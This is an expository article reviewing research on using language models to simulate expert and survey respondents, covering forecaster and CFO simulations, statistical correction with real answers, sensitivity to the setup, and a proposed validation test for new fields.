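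Written rules can help a model match experts' procedures, but only in the areas the rules cover. For example, when given a checklist-like request, most models planning cancer care made better decisions but also more unsupported claims. Giving a model current documents makes it less likely to reproduce what experts used to think.

Every quarter, the European Central Bank asks professional forecasters to predict inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of this survey, from 2013 to 2025. Each prompt combined the bank's latest press release and recent economic figures with a description of one of 2,368 economics specialists for the model to play.

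The median simulated forecast was about as accurate as the median human one, with identical average errors in seven of 16 comparisons. Accuracy was also comparable in the six rounds after the model's training data ended. Removing the specialists' descriptions changed the average error by only 0.01 percentage points. The descriptions also produced almost no disagreement among the simulated specialists. Forecasts of the next year's inflation typically had a standard deviation of 0.04 points in the simulated panel and 0.24 in the human one. A prompt like this can give a good central forecast, but it falls far short of matching the spread of human forecasts.

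### The simulated Survey of Professional Forecasters

Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, simulated named experts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which runs this American survey, publishes the names of recent contributors, so the researchers could look up their careers on LinkedIn and personal websites. They gave GPT-4o mini a prompt with five parts:

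1. **Identity:** the forecaster's name, education, job, employer, location and country of origin.
2. **Date:** the quarter of the survey, with an instruction to use nothing that became known later.
3. **Real-time data:** economic figures as they stood on that date, since statisticians often revise them afterwards.
4. **Past forecasts:** the real panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter.
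5. **Task:** numerical forecasts for the current quarter, the next four quarters, and this year and next.

For 1999 to 2023, the simulated median forecasts resembled the real ones and were often more accurate, especially for periods further ahead. Hansen and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt. Forecasts got slightly worse without the personal details, much worse without the real-time data, and worst without the past medians.

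Hansen and colleagues credit the model with extracting hidden information from past human forecasts, but it may simply be staying close to the previous median. Forecasts usually change little from one quarter to the next, so a program that just repeated the previous median would often be close to the new one. Comparing the model with such a program would show how much the model adds. The extra accuracy also doesn't show fidelity, because a model that predicts inflation better than the forecasters gives different answers from theirs.

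Hansen and colleagues report that the simulation also reproduced the spread of the human forecasts. But Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, point out that the individual simulated forecasts were visibly more concentrated than the human ones for most of the quarters and variables shown. The survey publishes individual answers without names, so Hansen's team could not give each simulated forecaster the record of the person it represented.

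The model might also have remembered what happened. When Hansen and colleagues asked it to recall past figures, its errors were on average 16 times as large as in its forecasts for the current quarter, so it was probably not copying remembered numbers. But it could still have drawn on a general memory that inflation rose in 2021.

Telling a model to ignore events after the simulated date seems to work fairly well. Wu, Xi and Xie, in *LLM Survey Framework*, had GPT-4.1 answer as American households on various dates. None of the simulated households knew of the September 11 attacks in August 2001, and all of them did in October. However, 5% knew of the Lehman Brothers bankruptcy a month before it happened. Later events may also affect a model's forecasts even when it answers that it hasn't heard of them.

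### Past answers and interviews

Graham and colleagues had the individual records that the forecasters' simulation lacked. Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks regularly ask chief financial officers (CFOs) to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 predicted 6,075 of these ratings from 2002 to 2025, using up to 12 of the same person's earlier ratings where they existed. Nobody publishes the individual ratings, so the model could not have memorised them. On a subset of 3,594 responses, the researchers varied what the prompt contained:

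| Information in the prompt | Share of the variation in real ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Company profile and web search | 10% |
| The person's past ratings | 31% |
| Past ratings and company profile | 36% |
| All three | 38% |

Giving the model a CFO's past ratings also improved spread match more than any role description has. The simulated ratings varied 26% as much as the real ones for CFOs who were new to the survey, and 90% as much for CFOs with past ratings. Some of this improvement is almost automatic, because a model that is told one person usually answers 40 and another 80 only has to repeat those numbers. But the simulated ratings still predicted the real ones after Graham and colleagues controlled for the person's previous rating and the company's average, so the model did more than repeat them. It was much worse at predicting how much revenue growth a CFO expected, explaining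 only 7% of the variation. Graham and colleagues do not claim that the model reasons as the executives do, so these results are not evidence of procedure match.

A long interview can replace a person's past answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people in depth, then had a model answer a long-running American social survey as each of them. The model reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own two weeks later.

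*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a result that seems to conflict with this. Digital twins with at least 500 earlier answers per person had a correlation of only 0.20 with the individuals they imitated. But accuracy and correlation measure different things. If 90% of people agree with a statement, a model that always agrees will be right 90% of the time without identifying anyone who disagrees. A model can therefore be highly accurate but poor at capturing what makes each person distinctive, which is what matters if a simulated panel is supposed to disagree like a real one.

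Past answers also help less when the new question is on a different topic. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave three open models 28 answers from each of about 600 Taiwanese voters, along with some personal details and the overall distribution of answers. The models then predicted those voters' answers to 14 other questions. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 52% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 47%, and a conventional program trained on other voters' answers scored 58%.

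The models failed worst on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, where they averaged 23% and the conventional program scored 56%. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models hedge on such a sensitive subject. But two of the three models spread their answers more widely than the real voters did, which doesn't look like hedging. The study tested fairly small models on voters, so the result may not carry over to experts. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a model could predict an economist's views on bank regulation from their views on trade.

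Predicting a whole group's answers is easier. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) define a model as worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people. On American polls from October and November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents. Adding 12 other models raised this by only 1.5 respondents. Including the real results of three other questions from the same survey in the prompt raised it by 7, and including ten raised it by 14.

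One real result helps correct a model's answers to related questions because its errors on those questions tend to run in the same direction. Results from other pollsters in the same week barely helped. Someone simulating a panel of oncologists could try this by asking real oncologists a few of the questions first, although Bang and colleagues tested only the general public.

### Training on worked reasoning

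Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, could in principle improve procedure match if the examples show how experts get from the evidence to a verdict. Support for this is thin, partly because experts did not always write the examples. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning small models raised their F1 scores on a clinical reasoning test by 8 to 12 points, but a larger model wrote the worked examples, so such training may pass on that model's way of reasoning rather than a doctor's.

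Worked examples can also help more in the prompt than as fine-tuning data. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning on them raised the accuracy of two 8-billion-parameter models by an average of 3.9 points. Putting two closely relevant examples in the prompt raised it more, and doing both worked best.

Most of these results measure whether answers are correct, and a model can reach a correct answer without an expert's reasons. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) comes closer to measuring the reasons. Three clinicians scored explanations from Qwen3-8B before and after training on 521 questions, without knowing which was which. When training corrected a wrong answer, clinical accuracy improved more than clarity or organisation did. When the answer was wrong both before and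 after training, clarity rose by 0.91 points and clinical accuracy by only 0.42, so training can evidently make a wrong explanation easier to read without making it much more accurate.

Researchers could directly test whether worked reasoning improves procedure match by training one copy of a model on experts' worked reasoning and another on the same experts' final answers. They could then change the evidence in new cases and compare how the copies' verdicts and the experts' verdicts change. If worked reasoning helps, the first copy's changes should be closer to the experts'.

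### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

A statistical correction doesn't require the simulated answers to be good. Researchers simulate a large number of experts, ask a random few of the real ones the same question, and use the difference to correct the total:

estimate = mean of simulated answers + mean of (real − simulated)

The variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is, has two parts:

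variance = var(simulated) / N + var(real − simulated) / n

Here N is the number of simulated answers and n is the number of experts with both a real and a simulated answer.

Suppose 70% of 1,000 simulated economists agree with a statement. Fifty real economists also answer, and the simulation overstates their agreement by 12 percentage points. Subtracting this error from 70% gives an estimate of 58%.

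Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.45, meaning the simulation gave the wrong answer for about 11 of the 50 economists. The variance is then 0.21 / 1,000 + 0.2025 / 50, or about 0.0043. Without the simulation, it would be 0.2436 / 50, or about 0.0049. Reducing it to 0.0043 by interviews alone would take about 57 economists, so the thousand simulated answers replace about seven interviews.

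The gain is small because the simulation has to track individuals, and getting the overall percentage right doesn't help with that. If the simulated answers had no relation to what the same economists really think, the 50 would do the work of only about 26, and the researcher would have been better off without the simulation. A refinement described by Hullman and colleagues prevents this by giving the simulated answers less weight when they are uninformative. With the best weight and a very large number of simulated answers, the formula is:

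effective number of experts = n / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers. Applied to the CFO study, this shows why past answers are valuable. With only a company profile and web search, r² was about 0.10, so 100 real CFOs would count as 111. With past ratings as well, r² was 0.38 and they would count as 161. The researcher would need past ratings for the CFOs who are only simulated, too.

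Gains in practice have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 simulated ones were as informative as, at most, 11,275 human decisions alone. Another project, on two large social surveys, found gains of up to 14%.

Bang and colleagues get more from a simulation by counting it as extra respondents, so that 50 real people plus a model worth 31 respondents are worth 81. But that total holds only on average over many questions, and each estimate keeps some of the model's error. In their older surveys, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. On one of those questions, the model could pull a good sample towards a wrong answer, so the correction is safer when a single question matters.

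### Why resemblance is not enough

Many researchers skip the correction. They show that simulated answers resemble real ones in one study, then use simulated answers alone in the next. Hullman and colleagues argue that this is fine for exploration, such as choosing which hypotheses to test, but not for confirming a result. Errors that cancel out in the average can still distort a comparison. For example, a simulation might overestimate a percentage by 5 points for economists in industry and underestimate it by 5 points for those in universities. If the two groups are the same size and actually agree, the overall percentage will be right, but the simulation will show a 10-point gap between them.

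Even labels that are 90% accurate can produce misleading results. In a demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, such labels biased a result by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

They also raise a fair objection to their own recommendation. By the time researchers have enough real answers to measure the simulation's error, those answers may be enough on their own. Saving seven interviews may be worth the trouble when the interviewees are scarce specialists, but not when the first 50 interviews have already answered the question.

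The correction also depends on who replies. Tigre and Souto simulated surveys in which people's willingness to answer depended on what they would have said. A large bias remained after correction, and the 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. Expert surveys are vulnerable to this because many specialists decline to take part. Only nine of 43 invited experts joined the ransomware panel, and they may have been unusually worried about AI. Tigre and Souto also cite a case in which correcting the overall result increased the bias for women by 58.5%, so a correction for all economists might make the estimate for labour economists worse.

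### How the setup can change the conclusion

Anyone who simulates people has to choose a model, a temperature and a prompt, and these choices can change the result. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 real people in 252 ways, varying the model, its settings, the personal details supplied and the number of questions presented at once. Among the real people, belief that the world is just correlated at 0.26 with a measure of racial preference. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With one version of GPT-3.5, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation from 0.24 to −0.18.

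Cummins then returned to a study in *Out of One, Many*, the paper that introduced silicon sampling. The study's GPT-3 sample had reproduced the pattern of relationships among real survey answers with a correlation of 0.72. Other setups gave correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. Depending on the setup, a researcher could have reported a clear success or a near failure from the same data without doing anything obviously wrong.

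Choosing the setup that best fits some real data is unreliable. Cummins did this with half of the 85 people, and the best setup gave a correlation of 0.169 when the true one was 0.165. For the other half, the same setup gave −0.02 when the true correlation was 0.357. Much of this mismatch comes from the small sample, since the two halves of the real data also differed a lot. In the reanalysis, which used 500 people, the best setup did almost as well on the second half as on the first. Expert panels are usually closer in size to 85 than to 500, so a simulated panel tuned to match a real one will probably match it less well on new questions.

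### A test for a new field

Suppose a medical regulator wants simulated epidemiologists to predict how real ones will judge new drug studies. A reasonable test could go like this:

1. **Write down the plan.** Before seeing any results, the regulator records the purpose, the scoring rule and the setups it will try. It chooses a setup using one set of studies and reports the results on another.
2. **Use questions newer than the training data.** The regulator collects 60 studies that appeared after the model's training ended and that no panel has publicly judged. Old questions can be very misleading. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on a famous American survey but only 13 to 79 on six other survey programmes, probably because it had seen some of the famous survey's results.
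3. **Include settled and contested studies.** Half of the 60 have flaws or strengths that nearly all epidemiologists would recognise, and the other half should divide them. The regulator reports the two halves separately, because a good score on settled studies can hide a poor one on contested studies.
4. **Recruit two human panels.** The regulator randomly divides 60 epidemiologists into two panels of 30. The agreement between the panels is the ceiling for the model.
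5. **Change the evidence and the style separately.** The epidemiologists and the model judge each study in several edited versions, like those of the drug study earlier, but no epidemiologist sees two versions of one study.
6. **Have specialists score the reasons blind.** Epidemiologists from outside both panels score written reasons from the model and from the panels without knowing who wrote them.

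If the second panel gives the first panel's modal answer on 24 of the 30 contested studies and the model does so on 21, the model is close to the ceiling of 24, although 21 out of 30 would look mediocre without that comparison. The second panel also shows how much disagreement is due to chance. On a question that divides the profession evenly, two random panels of 30 will often differ by 10 percentage points or more, so a gap of that size between the model and one panel is not evidence of a fault.

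In blind scoring, a polished style can reveal which reasons the model wrote or earn them higher marks. An editor can put all the reasons into the same format and cut them to a similar length, and the scorers should mark accuracy separately from clarity. The set should also include reasons from epidemiologists who voted with the minority. If the scorers mark those down as heavily as the model's reasons for the same verdict, they may be objecting to the verdict rather than to the model's reasoning.
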